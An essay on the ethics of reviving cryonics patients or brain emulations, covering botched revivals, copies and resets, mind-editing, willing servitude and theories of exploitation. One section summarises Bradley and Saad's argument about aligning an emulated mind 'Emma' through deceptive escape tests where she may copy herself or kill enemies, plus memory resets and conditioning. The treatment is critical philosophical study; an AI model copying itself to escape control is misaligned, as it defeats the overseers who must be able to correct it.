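A reviver will probably revive some people badly before it learns to do it well. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) expects most early brain emulations to go mad or attempt suicide, because their makers will get some important detail wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion. He adds that many of the first emulations might be cryonics patients, whom the law counts as dead, if researchers find it easier to get legal permission to dissect and experiment with their brains.

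Story considers a failed revival that causes a few minutes of pain and confusion before the patient dies for good. He treats this as roughly as bad as never waking, which is reasonable for a single attempt. But a reviver with a scan can try again, and a thousand failed attempts would add up to days of pain and confusion, even though no later version of the patient would remember them.

A partial success could be much worse. In an earlier article on the same subject, Story imagines a patient whose brain was damaged during preservation. Advanced technology keeps her alive for centuries with severe dementia, unable to enjoy her life or to end it. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes Sandberg's warning that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations whom we would have a duty to look after. Researchers might have no right to switch these emulations off, and it is unclear whether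 they could store them and try to make a better version. Storage seems the best choice if the damaged mind is suffering, because a paused program feels nothing. But researchers would first have to recognise the suffering, and the mind may be too damaged to report it.

Minds rebuilt from records have a worse problem, because there are many more ways to get a mind wrong than right. Turchin points out that for every correct description n bits long, there are n with exactly one bit wrong and many more with several wrong.

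A resurrection simulation would hurt people even if it worked perfectly, because they would have to relive their lives. Critics call creating suffering minds inside a computer *mindcrime*. Turchin proposes skipping unbearable pain, but this would help most people very little, because he sets the threshold above anything they ever feel to keep the gaps from changing who they are. A mother who lost a child to diphtheria in 1880 would probably have to watch the child die again.

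A lower threshold would spare people more suffering, but Turchin concedes that it would make the revived minds less accurate. Anyone who wants an exact copy of themselves has to relive all the suffering of their life, and he doubts that everybody would accept this, even with paradise at the end. The AI cannot avoid the suffering by calculating its effects, because if it could predict a mind's later states without running the mind, it would not need the simulation.

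Turchin therefore suggests leaving some of the results to chance. Suppose a man had toothache all night and then had to decide whether to pay for an implant, and no record shows what he decided. A full simulation of the night would predict his decision, but it would also create a second night of toothache. Either the man who died would suffer it again, or someone new would suffer it only because another man once did. The AI can instead skip the night and pick a decision at random, at the risk of giving the man a choice he never made.

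### Copies, speed and resets

Once the reviver has a working emulation of the woman, making a second one requires only the hardware to run it. Hanson warns that if an emulation loses even one copy to pirates, millions of illicit copies might be tortured into working as slaves in secret. He expects emulations to take precautions, such as artificial skulls that destroy their contents if anyone breaks in, and to be wary of travelling as data. The woman can't take any precautions, because other people have had her brain for three hundred years by the time she wakes.

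The computation needed to run so many minds might not deter anyone either. In *Recreational Cryonics*, the LessWrong user topynate (2014) imagines a superintelligence that decides to carry out every thought experiment people have ever devised, many of which involve terrible things happening to someone. If ten billion people had a thousand ideas each, and each idea took 10^30 operations, the superintelligence would need 10^43 operations. By topynate's estimate, a computer weighing 10,000 tonnes could do this in one second while running far below the physical limits of efficiency. If these very rough numbers are anywhere near right, such an agent would save almost no computation by leaving a revived person alone.

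The reviver can also choose how fast the revived mind runs. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg has asked whether emulations should have a right to live in real time so that they can interact properly with the society outside. At 10,000 times normal speed, a one-minute telephone call to someone outside would take her about a week. She would effectively be in solitary confinement unless the reviver ran other minds at the same speed.

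Resetting makes it possible to hurt someone without leaving a trace. The LessWrong post *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation* begins with someone who seizes a man off the street, scans his brain, tortures him, and then restores his mind and body as though it had never happened. The writer is fairly sure that this is wrong. The reset prevents the trauma and injuries that are a large part of what makes torture so bad, but the man was still in pain while it lasted. The reset also leaves no witness, because the victim no longer remembers the torture. Hanson notes that even without a reset, torturing an emulation need leave no direct physical evidence.

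Resets would also help a reviver that wanted to break somebody's will. Hanson thinks that crude methods, such as drugs or even torture, might change a person's values very fast if combined with the ability to restart from exactly the same state. He does not advocate this and suspects that nobody would need it, because people's values vary enough already, but he expects that someone would do it if it worked. An interrogator can try only one opening on a human prisoner, who remembers it, but could try ten thousand on an emulation by resetting it each time, then keep the version that gave in.

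### An economy of copies

Most of Hanson's essay is about how copying affects wages, which doesn't depend on anyone being cruel. He imagines a contract lawyer who has become an emulation and doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. The copy would start without her possessions, spouse or job, but it could earn a lawyer's wage. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find life worth living on that wage. If wages are high enough, she agrees even if the copy has to take out a loan to buy its own computer.

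A contract lawyer who can be copied has reason to agree to another copy as long as wages stay above her minimum. The number of contract lawyers therefore grows until the wage falls to the lowest she would accept. Lawyers who refuse to copy themselves cannot prevent this, because a few willing ones are enough, provided there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up. Before long, copies of this one lawyer make up a large share of all contract lawyers.

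Values then begin to change too, because copying favours capable people who value life even when it is hard and will work for very little. Lenders speed this up by looking for such people, who are the most likely to repay. Hanson expects wages to fall towards subsistence, which for an emulation means the cost of computers, energy, cooling and other basic needs. He does not expect emulations to become as poor as possible, because some leisure would make them more productive, but they would give up any comforts that did not earn back their cost.

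Hanson thinks these lives could still be good. In 1994 he argued that people who make many copies show they prefer many poorer copies to one richer one, much as parents accept the expense of children. His book *The Age of Em*, which the economist Bryan Caplan reviewed critically for Econlib (2016), gives further reasons. Poor emulations need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, sickness, dirt or sudden death. Most jobs would be at least modestly interesting because machines would do the dull ones, and poverty would carry less shame because nearly everyone would be poor. Emulations could also have excellent entertainment and a comfortable, indefinite retirement.

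Caplan asks why owners would not threaten their workers with the miseries that Hanson says the workers could avoid, and carry out the threats to make them credible. Hanson argued that pain must be a poor motivator in advanced jobs because employers today so rarely use it. Caplan replies that employers don't use it because free workers would quit. Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union used it without restraint on workers who could not quit, and even Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear of execution.

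This is a good reply because Hanson's reassurance depends on workers being able to refuse. The contract lawyer's copies have lives worth living because she would not have agreed to be copied otherwise. A reviver who owns the woman's file does not need her consent, and profits from making more copies as long as each one earns more than it costs to run. Hanson thought it especially unwise to treat emulations as property, partly because sharply segregated groups are more likely to revolt.

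Hanson also assumes that emulation arrives before human-level AI, but human-level AI now looks much more likely to come first. In that case the woman might not earn enough to pay for her own computing. She would have to live on savings or charity, and the reviver could pause her when they ran out.

### Making a revived mind obedient

Caplan expects employers to copy mainly humble workaholics who serve without complaint. A reviver could also train someone with other qualities to behave that way. *Alignment* means making an AI's goals fit those of humans so that it does not become dangerous. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that alignment could easily wrong an AI whose interests matter morally.

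Their main example is Emma, an emulation that a company called OpenMind builds in 2080 by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She spends the equivalent of several million years in a state too disordered for beliefs or desires, and roughly another million in something like dreaming or psychosis. Once she can think clearly, OpenMind tests her by making her believe she has escaped into the real world and giving her apparent chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again. It makes her feel stress and fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. It also finds that she does many office tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday, so it keeps returning her to that state. This stage lasts about ten million years for her and just under two years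 for the company. Copies of Emma then go through another ten billion years of tests before general release.

Bradley and Saad identify ten ways OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma: it creates her for such a purpose, destroys versions of her, makes her suffer, and deceives, brainwashes, spies on, exploits, confines, stunts and disenfranchises her. They add that a mind so unlike ours might suffer in ways we cannot imagine. They argue that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such minds until somebody solves these problems, even if there is only a 1 percent chance that Emma has interests like a human's. They do not claim that her treatment would be typical or that ethical alignment is impossible.

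OpenMind might reply that it can make up for the harm by giving Emma a great deal of pleasure. Bradley and Saad doubt that a company would pay for this, since most people prefer cheap meat to meat from animals that lived well. They also deny that the pleasure would remove the wrong. A man who punches a colleague has wronged her even if he once helped her get a large pay rise. Pleasure given to later Emmas also does not benefit the earlier ones that OpenMind deleted.

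OpenMind might also argue that a less scrupulous competitor would get there first if it slowed down. Bradley and Saad answer that if every company reasons this way, together they create the race they all fear. They are equally doubtful about getting Emma's consent, because the company would have to start shaping her before she could give it, and could not properly inform her while the tests depend on deceiving her.

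The argument only partly applies to the woman. Emma starts as an average of many people, and OpenMind has to turn that average into a working mind by trial and error. A good scan of the woman would wake up coherent, so she could avoid the millions of years of confusion. In Bradley and Saad's story, uploading particular people is a much harder technical problem that OpenMind has not solved. The woman may also have asked somebody to revive her, so waking her is less obviously wrong in itself.

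Brainwashing the revived woman, however, would be worse than brainwashing Emma. OpenMind shapes the only values Emma has ever had, while the reviver would erase values that the woman formed over a lifetime. The reviver would also have a weaker claim to self-defence, because one woman in a repaired body is hardly a danger to an agent that can raise the dead. She might become dangerous as an emulation that can copy itself and think very fast, but the reviver would have given her those powers. Bradley and Saad similarly argue that OpenMind can hardly plead self-defence for destroying Emma, since it knew the danger when it created her.

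### Does it matter if she enjoys it?

A reviver that can edit minds could make a revived woman love her work as a servant. She would never want to leave, and if anyone asked, she would say truthfully that she was happy. Philosophers disagree about whether creating servants like this would be wrong.

In *Designing People to Serve* (2011), the philosopher Steve Petersen imagines the Person-o-Matic, a machine that makes an artificial person to almost any specification, out of metal or biological molecules. He asks which buttons it would be permissible to press. A discussion of the argument published by IEET, a technology ethics institute, starts with the easiest case, an organic person whose desires nobody can predict. Making such a person must be permissible if having children is. Petersen argues that it is also permissible to make a person who wants above all to serve us, because the servant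 has not lost an earlier life or ambitions and gets to do what it most wants.

Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that creating willing servants is wrong, other things being equal, even if they enjoy their work, never have to do anything immoral, could leave whenever they liked, and have wanted to serve since they came into existence. He thinks their autonomy is still impaired, because a being that always finds out what somebody else wants, and then wants that, hardly governs itself. He compares the servant to a wife in an example by the philosopher Thomas Hill, who wears what her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. The servant is even less autonomous than the wife, because she has at least some desires of her own.

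Bales also objects to how the servants get their desires. Everybody's desires have outside causes, but most people's desires were not created by an agent for its own benefit. To show that the history of a desire matters, he uses a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is an industrious graduate student. Beth is less industrious and is thriving in her own way, until the dean hypnotises her to make her like Ann. The two women now have much the same psychology, but it seems natural to think that only Ann is autonomous. Anyone who thinks that autonomy depends solely on what a person is like now has to deny that difference, and Bales admits that his assumptions are controversial.

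Like Beth, an edited woman had a life and desires before someone changed her. Petersen's machine makes new people, and Bales explicitly leaves aside cases in which someone overwrites earlier desires. If the woman is still the same person after the edit, the reviver has done to her what the dean did to Beth. If the edit was so thorough that she is somebody else, the reviver has made a willing servant out of a dead woman's brain, and the woman herself is still dead. Petersen's argument might defend creating the servant, but it cannot show that anyone revived the woman or treated her well.

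The woman's contentment still matters, because a happy servant suffers less than a miserable one, and most people would choose to be happy if the reviver were going to keep them working anyway. But her contentment would also make a rescue harder. Someone who later wanted to restore her old desires would have to do so against her present wishes, editing her without consent a second time.

### When there is no way out

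A prisoner in terrible pain can usually expect to die eventually. Story defines a trap situation as one in which a person's life has permanently ceased to be worth living and the person cannot end it. His present-day examples are patients with late-stage Alzheimer's disease or untreatable depression, and prisoners being slowly tortured to death. The idea depends on death not being the worst thing that can happen to someone, which Story says is compatible with all the main philosophical views of death.

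A revived person whom researchers keep alive for agonizing study is in such a trap. In Story's earlier version of that case, few people from the twenty-first century have survived in storage, so the researchers consider her too valuable to let die, which prolongs her suffering.

The woman in the technology company's virtual world is trapped too. Story imagines the company running that world at 10,000 times normal speed for 50 years, which gives her 500,000 years of tedium, about a hundred times as long as people have had writing. The company never tortures her, but boredom that would be a minor complaint over an afternoon becomes one of the worst fates anyone has described. It is hard to know whether a human mind could stay bored for so long without breaking down. Hanson suspects that emulations might go mad or lose the ability to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience.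 If so, the company would have to reset her from time to time, and she would begin the same tedium again without knowing it.

An emulation is easier to trap than Story's definition might suggest. Someone with a body can often find a way to die, but an emulation would have to delete herself and every stored copy, and she probably can't reach those copies or even find out how many there are. If she deleted only the running program, the reviver could restart her from the last save, so she can die permanently only if the reviver lets her.

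### Harms that need no malice

Only a malicious reviver would torture the woman out of hatred. A reviver that was merely indifferent to her could run copies of her for profit or study her in painful ways if it had something to gain. Even a reviver that sincerely wanted her to do well could cause many other harms.

An agent that means well can still harm the people it revives. Early revivals may be botched, since a doctor who refuses to try until success is certain may never revive anyone. In Turchin's simulation, people relive their suffering even though the AI runs it for their benefit. A well-meant ban on suicide can also trap a patient who cannot adjust to an unfamiliar society, even if the people who look after her are kind.

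A kind reviver might also be tempted to solve such problems by editing the person's mind. Turchin thinks most people who did not want to live had problems the AI could solve, such as unrequited love, humiliation or intense pain. For extreme cases, he suggests splitting the person into two personalities, one made of the parts that want to live and one made of the parts that want to disappear, and switching off the second. The survivor would be glad to be alive, but the AI would have dealt with the woman's request to die by removing the part of her that made it, much as the dean dealt with Beth's lack of interest in work.

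Deception can also be well meant. A believer who wakes in Turchin's simulation of the afterlife her religion promised is less frightened than she would be in a laboratory. But she does not know where she is or who is in charge, and she may pray or confess to the reviver. Turchin would have the AI tell her the truth gradually, so whether the deception is acceptable depends largely on how long that takes and whether she can ask to hear the truth sooner.

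Chomanski discusses what would make this much power over another person acceptable. He imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life. In return, the genie implants a device that lets a man named Balthasar change the child's moods, personality and intelligence, or kill the child, by remote control. Chomanski thinks it would be permissible to accept the offer if Balthasar and everyone else could be relied on to do what justice requires, but not if people were selfish and cruel. Real people are somewhere in between, so he concludes that the answer depends on whether institutions stop the powerful from abusing the vulnerable. He thinks many competing institutions would do this better than a single central authority.

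Even a perfectly just Balthasar could be wrong about what a woman born three centuries earlier needs. Competition among hosts would help with that too, because she could ask a different host to run her. But moving would protect her only if the old host deleted its copies of her, and she could not check that it had.

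## Can revival be exploitation if the revived person gains from it?

Suppose the reviver wakes the woman preserved in liquid nitrogen to work for it, and she has to do the work. Her mind is intact, nobody hurts her or edits her desires, and her second life is worth living. She might well prefer this to staying dead. Many people would still feel that the reviver has taken advantage of her, though it is surprisingly hard to explain how.

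Suppose staying dead counts as 0 for the woman, a life in the reviver's service as 20, and a free life as 80. The reviver loses 10 by reviving her and gains 50 from her service. If it revives her into service, she gains 20 and it gains 40 overall. If it revives her and lets her go, she gains 80 and it loses 10. If it leaves her in the tank, neither gains anything. These invented figures put her life and the reviver's gains on one scale, which is a lot to assume if the reviver is a company or an AI, but much of the argument depends only on which option each side prefers.

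### Using someone and merely using her

The best-known objection to reviving someone for her work comes from Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he held that we must never treat humanity, in ourselves or in anyone else, merely as a means, but always also as an end. The word "merely" matters because using someone is not always wrong. A patient uses her surgeon to get well and the surgeon uses her to earn a living, but neither wrongs the other, because each agreed to the arrangement and could have refused. Kant's example of treating someone merely as a means is a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he cannot keep. The lender cannot agree to the deception, because it works only while he is unaware of it.

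A reviver may therefore want something from the woman. A historian who wakes her to hear about life in 2026 has not merely used her if he asks for an interview, accepts a refusal and looks after her either way. His motives may even be entirely selfish. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit describes a gangster who regards other people as mere tools but pays for his coffee. His attitude to the coffee seller is bad, but he does not wrong the seller by buying the coffee. Likewise, a coldly self-interested reviver that gave the woman fair terms and let her leave would have a bad attitude to her but would not wrong her.

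Reviving her into service breaks Kant's rule if she cannot refuse. Her gain of 20 does not change this, because Kant thought that a person has a dignity and not a price, so no benefit to her gives anyone the right to use her. The rule gives less guidance about a reviver that lets her refuse but demands terms heavily in its own favor. Philosophers assess that case using the concept of exploitation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines as taking unfair advantage of someone. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff gives a Kantian account of exploitation, in which the exploiter uses a person's vulnerable circumstances to make her comply with terms that violate norms of fairness.

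Kant's rule doesn't forbid leaving the woman dead, since that uses nobody. Kant also recognised a duty to help others, but it leaves people considerable choice about whom they help and how much.

### If she is the woman who died

If psychological continuity is enough for survival, revival is a rescue, and people already have firm opinions about rescuers who charge. Alan Wertheimer discusses a rescuer who demands $10,000 to save a drowning man. Rendall (2011) points out in *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation* that such a fee might be understandable if the rescue were dangerous or costly, but not if the rescuer only has to throw a rope from the river bank. The drowning man gains far more than the rescuer, since he values his life at much more than $10,000, but the rescuer still exploits him. Wertheimer says the same of a doctor who overcharges for a life-saving operation.

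The drowning man is better off than if nobody had come, but worse off than if he had received a fair offer. Suppose fair terms would have left the woman 60 better off than dead. Service leaves her only 20 better off, which is 40 less than she should have had. Whether this is exploitation depends on which terms count as fair, and there are several ways to decide that.

Some philosophers think it matters how the victim got into trouble. On Hillel Steiner's account, one person exploits another only if an earlier injustice has improved the terms the exploiter can get. Cancer killed the woman and no one wronged her, so by this test the reviver could ask for anything without exploiting her, unless it had unjustly stopped others from reviving her. Matt Zwolinski replies with the case of a woman who is stranded in the desert through her own bad planning and whose rescuer demands everything she owns.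 No one wronged her before he arrived, but his offer is clearly exploitative.

The reviver's best defence is that it was free to leave the woman dead, but gave her a life she prefers to death. This defence relies on what philosophers call the *non-worseness claim*: if one party has a right to have no dealings with another, then dealing with her cannot be morally worse than leaving her alone, provided that both gain, both consent and nobody else suffers. People who sell generators at inflated prices after a hurricane anger many people, though they help the victims more than people who stay at home do.

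Most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt the nonworseness claim. David Faraci notes in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* that even Wertheimer, whose discussion of the claim others usually cite, rejects it. The claim also offers the reviver less reassurance than it seems to. If exploiting the woman is seriously wrong, and leaving her dead is no better, then perhaps leaving her dead is seriously wrong too.

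Joe Horton draws roughly that conclusion in *The Exploitation Problem* (2019). In his example, a stranger named Bob needs $1,000 for an operation to save his sight. You offer him the money on the condition that he works in your sweatshop for 100 days, 16 hours a day, without breaks. Bob would gladly accept. Horton argues that it would be wrong either to make this offer or to keep your money. Bob's labour is worth much more to you than $1,000, so you could ask for less work in decent conditions and still break even. In Horton's view, it is wrong not to spare someone a significant harm when you can do so without making yourself or others worse off and without violating any moral constraint.

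The woman's case works the same way if the reviver can shorten her service. Suppose her loss and the reviver's gain are both proportional to the length of her service. The full service takes 60 from her and gives the reviver 50. A fifth of it would take 12 from her, leaving her with a life worth 68, and give the reviver 10, exactly enough to make up for what it loses by reviving her. On Horton's principle, the reviver must offer her at least that. Full service and leaving her dead are both wrong, but of the two the reviver should choose full service. This view is demanding because an agent would have to revive everyone whose work could make up for what it loses by reviving them.

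Muñoz objects in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism* that a break-even deal may not exist. His example is Hong Kong, where many foreign domestic workers work 15 hours a day, six days a week, and must leave the country if they lose their job and cannot find another within two weeks. The arrangement exploits them, but nobody knows which terms would leave the city neither better nor worse off than if it closed its borders. The reviver's job might also be impossible to divide. If it needs someone to crew a spaceship for a century, a fifth of that time is no use to it. It can then only leave the woman dead, revive her into full service, or revive her and give her freedom at a loss of 10, and Horton's principle does not require it to accept that loss.

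### When doing less is worse than doing nothing

Muñoz thinks that the reviver might still wrong the woman in that case, even if it could permissibly have left her dead. To show how this is possible, he uses another of Horton's puzzles, the *all-or-nothing problem*. A building is about to collapse on two children. You can hold open a small gap and save one of them, or a larger gap and save both, but either will crush your arms. It seems permissible to keep your arms and save nobody, but wrong to save only one child, since saving both would injure you no more. Together, these judgments seem to imply that you should save nobody rather than one, which is absurd.

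A charitable reviver could face the same choice. Suppose it wants nothing from the woman and will spend 10 to wake her, either into a dull institution, worth 20 to her, or into a free life, worth 80. If it carelessly chooses the institution, it has wronged her, even though it might have been entitled to spend the money on something else and nobody would advise it to leave her dead instead.

Horton answers that your willingness matters. If you are willing to lose your arms to save one child, that loss no longer excuses you from saving the other, so you must save both. Theron Pummer raises a difficulty in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019). Suppose two people each let the children die, and only one of them was willing to make the sacrifice. On Horton's view, only the willing person did wrong, so the view seems to require less of people who are unwilling to make sacrifices.

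Pummer would give up the step that leads to the absurd conclusion. He imagines a button that saves a hundred children but drops you into a pit of red-hot coals. A second button does the same and also saves another child's foot. It is wrong to press the first button when you could press the second, but it would be ridiculous to say that anyone who won't save the foot must let the hundred die. Pummer proposes that an act can be wrong and still be permissible given that you are not going to do the best thing. By the same reasoning, a reviver that will not give the woman 80 may give her 20, but its choice is still not acceptable overall.

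Muñoz reaches a similar result with *prerogatives*, permissions to avoid a sacrifice. Losing your arms is a large sacrifice, so you have a prerogative to save nobody. You have no prerogative to save one child rather than two, because that spares you nothing. An act can therefore be wrong without being worse than a permissible one, so the non-worseness claim does not prove that exploiting people is permissible.

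However, as Muñoz says, it does not follow that service is wrong. Saving the second child takes no extra sacrifice, but freeing the woman costs the reviver 50 compared with keeping her at work. The reviver can claim a prerogative to avoid that loss. Muñoz thinks this reply would fail if exploitation violated a moral restriction, since nobody has a prerogative to enrich himself by violating people's rights. One plausible restriction is against taking the woman's labour without her agreement. Her labour is her own, so a reviver that forgoes it loses nothing it was entitled to.

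That makes her consent very important. Ferguson (2024) argues in *Exploitation's grounding problem* that a worker's valid consent makes an unfair deal permissible, just as consent turns an assault into a boxing match. If workers have rights over their own labour, he sees no good reason why they could not waive their claim to a fair price. On his view, exploitation is wrong only when the consent is invalid.

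But the woman is dead when the reviver decides to wake her, so she cannot accept an offer then. Whether she could have agreed in advance is a separate question. If the reviver waits to ask her until she is awake, it has already spent the 10 and she is already alive, so warning that it will switch her off if she refuses is a threat to kill her rather than an offer to save her from death. A rescuer who pulls a man out of a river may perhaps bill him, but may not throw him back for failing to pay. The non-worseness claim can at most defend the decision to wake her, not a right to enforce the service afterwards.

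### If she is somebody new

Suppose that an emulation of the woman is a different person who merely remembers her life. The reviver has then created someone, and the closest comparison is having a child. In *The Paradox of Future Individuals*, Kavka (1982) imagines a couple who sign a binding contract with a wealthy man to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to be his slave, in return for $50,000. The child's life is hard but worth living. Kavka calls what the couple did outrageous, and nearly everyone agrees.

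It is hard to say whom the couple wronged, a difficulty known as the *non-identity problem*. A child's identity depends on which egg and sperm meet, and without the contract the couple would almost certainly have conceived at another moment, or not at all, so the slave could not have been born free. If an act is bad only when it is bad for somebody, and the slave's life is worth living, the couple seem to have done nothing bad.

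Revival differs from conception because the reviver could start exactly the same emulation from the same scan without requiring service, and let it go. A mind with a life worth 20 could therefore have had one worth 80, so it has an ordinary complaint that the slave child lacks. It loses that complaint entirely only if the reviver would not have run the scan without the prospect of service. A mind rebuilt from records also loses it if a reviver looking for workers would fill the gaps differently and so produce a different person.

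A few philosophers accept that the couple did nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes David Boonin's explanation of why the act still feels wrong. He argues that people who are badly off have usually lost something through someone else's act, and we forget that the slave child has not. But philosophers have understood this distinction for forty years, and most still think the couple acted wrongly. Boonin's defence would also apply to the reviver only if the emulation could not have existed on better terms.

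David Heyd goes further and denies that anyone can compare existing with never existing, so he thinks creating a person cannot harm that person, however terrible the life. He concludes that such choices fall outside ordinary ethics and are neither wrong nor permissible. This view avoids the puzzle, but it seems to have a serious drawback. It implies that a reviver that created minds in order to torture them would not wrong them by creating them, though the torture itself could still be wrong.

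Other philosophers think an act can violate a person's rights without leaving her worse off. In one example, an airline agent refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes and kills everyone aboard. The refusal saved his life but still wronged him. Similarly, the couple may wrong the slave child because everyone has a right not to be a slave. David Velleman describes life as a predicament for which parents must equip their children. He thinks a child has a right to be born into good enough circumstances, and that being glad to be alive does not waive it. A revived mind faces an unusually difficult predicament, because it wakes in a strange century without money or relatives and may need the reviver's hardware to go on existing. On Velleman's view, an agent that puts somebody in that position should help her cope, so charging her for the help looks like a failure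 of duty.

Parfit objected that a person who does not regret the act that created her may in effect have waived her right. Surgeons cut open unconscious patients without permission, and nobody minds, because the patients would have agreed. Rendall answers with a housing shortage in which 1,000 people want ten flats. If applicants can waive their right to a habitable flat, landlords will choose those who waive the most. Each successful tenant is glad she could waive it, since otherwise somebody else would have got the flat, but tenants as a group live in worse conditions and landlords make more money. We therefore forbid the waiver. Revival could work the same way if there were a thousand preserved brains and only enough hardware to run ten. Each revived person would be pleased to have offered more work than the others, but the dead as a group would get the worst terms they could bear.

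The appeal to rights may imply that too many people act wrongly. Suppose a couple are slaves and any child of theirs will be a slave. The child's rights are violated just as much as in Kavka's case, but few people would blame the parents. The obvious difference is that the enslaved parents take nothing from the child, and several philosophers conclude that Kavka's couple acted wrongly by exploiting their son.

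Rendall's version of this answer gives creators two duties, to ensure that the people they create have enough and to leave them a fair share. He illustrates the second with another of Kavka's cases, a pill that heightens sexual pleasure but causes a mild birth defect, such as a missing thumb. The child has enough, since a person can live well without a thumb, but the mother has taken more than her share. Rendall thinks parents may legitimately expect something in return for creating a life, because doing so produces a large benefit and places some burden on them. He finds nothing wrong with a poor couple whose daughter has to work from age fourteen to support the family, but they would be exploiting her if they spent her wages on luxuries.

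Kavka's couple can demand so much because they have a monopoly. They can choose among possible children, but each possible child has only one pair of possible parents. Rendall argues that if the children could choose among parents, they would easily find some who did not want to sell them. To the worry that possible children would compete by offering up their freedom, he answers that most parents do not want it, because they enjoy seeing their children do well. This answer holds for relatives who revive someone they love, but not for a company that revives people for profit, which might accept whatever the most desperate would offer.

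On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, whoever enjoys it, so people who hold this view do not need to know whether the woman is the same person. If the reviver's gains count like hers, doing nothing gives a total of 0, service 60 and free revival 70, so they would narrowly prefer to free her. If her service were worth more than 60 to the reviver, they would prefer to keep her at work.

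| View | Leave her dead | Revive her into service | Revive her free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant's rule | Permissible | Wrong if she cannot refuse | Permissible |
| Non-worseness claim | Permissible | No worse than leaving her dead, if she consents | Permissible |
| Horton | Wrong if lighter service would cover the cost | Wrong if lighter service would cover the cost | Permissible |
| Muñoz | Permissible | Can be wrong, though no worse than leaving her dead | Permissible |
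| Ferguson | Permissible | Wrong only without valid consent | Permissible |
| Boonin | Permissible | Permissible if she could not exist otherwise | Permissible |
| Velleman | Permissible | Wrong if it is not a good enough start in life | Permissible |
| Rendall | Permissible | Wrong if the reviver takes more than its share | Permissible |
| Total view | Worst | Better | Best |

Free revival is not wrong on any of these views. They differ most on full service, but some of that difference disappears once the woman is awake. She is then an existing person on either account of identity, and how the reviver treats her from then on cannot change who she is. Boonin's argument might excuse the reviver for creating her, but it does not excuse forcing her to work, just as it would not excuse Kavka's couple for beating their son.

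### What if the reviver is kind?

Even the free life may be less free than the number 80 implies. Republican philosophers, named after the Roman republic and not the American party, think of freedom as the absence of a master. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit discusses a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave does much as he likes, but only while the master allows it, and he has every reason to keep the master in a good mood. Pettit calls this *domination* and thinks the slave is unfree however well things go. A woman who runs on the reviver's computers is in the same position, whether or not she has to work.

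Nicholas Vrousalis builds a theory of exploitation on this idea. In his view, one person dominates another by getting her to treat his power over her as a reason to do something, and exploits her if he does this to enrich himself. If the reviver asks the woman for help and counts on her remembering who controls the power supply, then on Vrousalis's account the reviver exploits her even if the terms are fair. Richard Arneson objects that using someone's need is harmless if the price is fair. A man who sells sandwiches profits from his customers' hunger, but he does them no wrong if he charges an ordinary price. This objection works for sandwiches because a hungry customer can usually go to another shop. The woman has nowhere else to go, and fair terms now do not protect her later.

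Another reply to republicans is that patients and children also depend completely on someone else's goodwill, and few people think surgery and parenthood are wrong for that reason. Republicans can answer that other people keep surgeons and parents in check. Surgeons and parents also have a duty to end the dependence, by waking the patient or raising the child to be independent.

The comparison with patients and children shows that complete dependence can be acceptable for a time, so republicans need not conclude that the reviver should have left the woman dead. A shipwrecked sailor is better off on an island with one powerful inhabitant than in the sea. But the comparison also implies that the reviver should reduce her dependence, perhaps by giving her control of her own hardware and copies or by submitting to a court that could take her side. If it could easily do this but keeps its power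 over her for convenience, it wrongs her even if it never uses that power.

### What could a reviver fairly ask for?

A reviver that hopes to gain does not have to give the woman everything. If the service can be divided, a range of deals is possible, and the main theories of fair exchange differ on which are fair.

| Share of the full service | Worth to her | Gain to the reviver | Why someone might think it fair |
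|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | −10 | It is a gift |
| 20 percent | 68 | 0 | The reviver breaks even |
| 77 percent | 34 | 28 | It is the Nash bargain |
| 82 percent | 31 | 31 | Both gain equally |
| 100 percent | 20 | 40 | She prefers it to death |

The *Nash bargain* is the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The mathematician John Nash argued that rational bargainers would settle on it. Here, both the Nash bargain and an equal division of the gains require more than three quarters of the full service. Both calculations take as given that the woman starts out dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of why equal gains are a poor test of fairness in a rescue. A lost hiker who values her life at $1 million pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. She receives 99.9 percent of the benefit, so by this test she is exploiting the man who sold her the water.

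Wertheimer suggests comparing the price with what people would pay in a competitive market where nobody could take special advantage of another's ignorance or distress. John Locke made a similar point in 1695. If anchors normally sell for £100, it is unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for one. Nobody knows the ordinary price of a resurrection, but if many revivers competed for the woman, they would presumably bid the price down to their costs plus a normal profit. If she did a quarter of the service, she would have 65 and the reviver would gain 2.5, a 25 percent return on its outlay. Once revival became cheap and routine, the reviver would be like the man on the bank with a rope and should ask for very little.

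Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder think that a fair deal must also meet the weaker party's basic needs. This works better as a minimum than as a complete theory, since two poor people can trade fairly without meeting each other's needs, and one rich man can cheat another when selling him a yacht. As a minimum, it means the woman should have enough to live decently while she repays the reviver, however much the reviver has spent.

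The form of the payment matters as much as its size. Fair terms would state what she owes as a fixed sum, so that she knows when she has paid it off. The reviver could not keep adding charges for the computing she runs on, because she might then never get out of debt. She could choose other work and pay in money. If she refused to pay, the reviver would have only the remedies of an ordinary creditor and could not delete her. If it ran a thousand copies from one scan, it could not charge each of them the full cost of the scan. Someone other than the reviver should decide whether it has kept to the terms.

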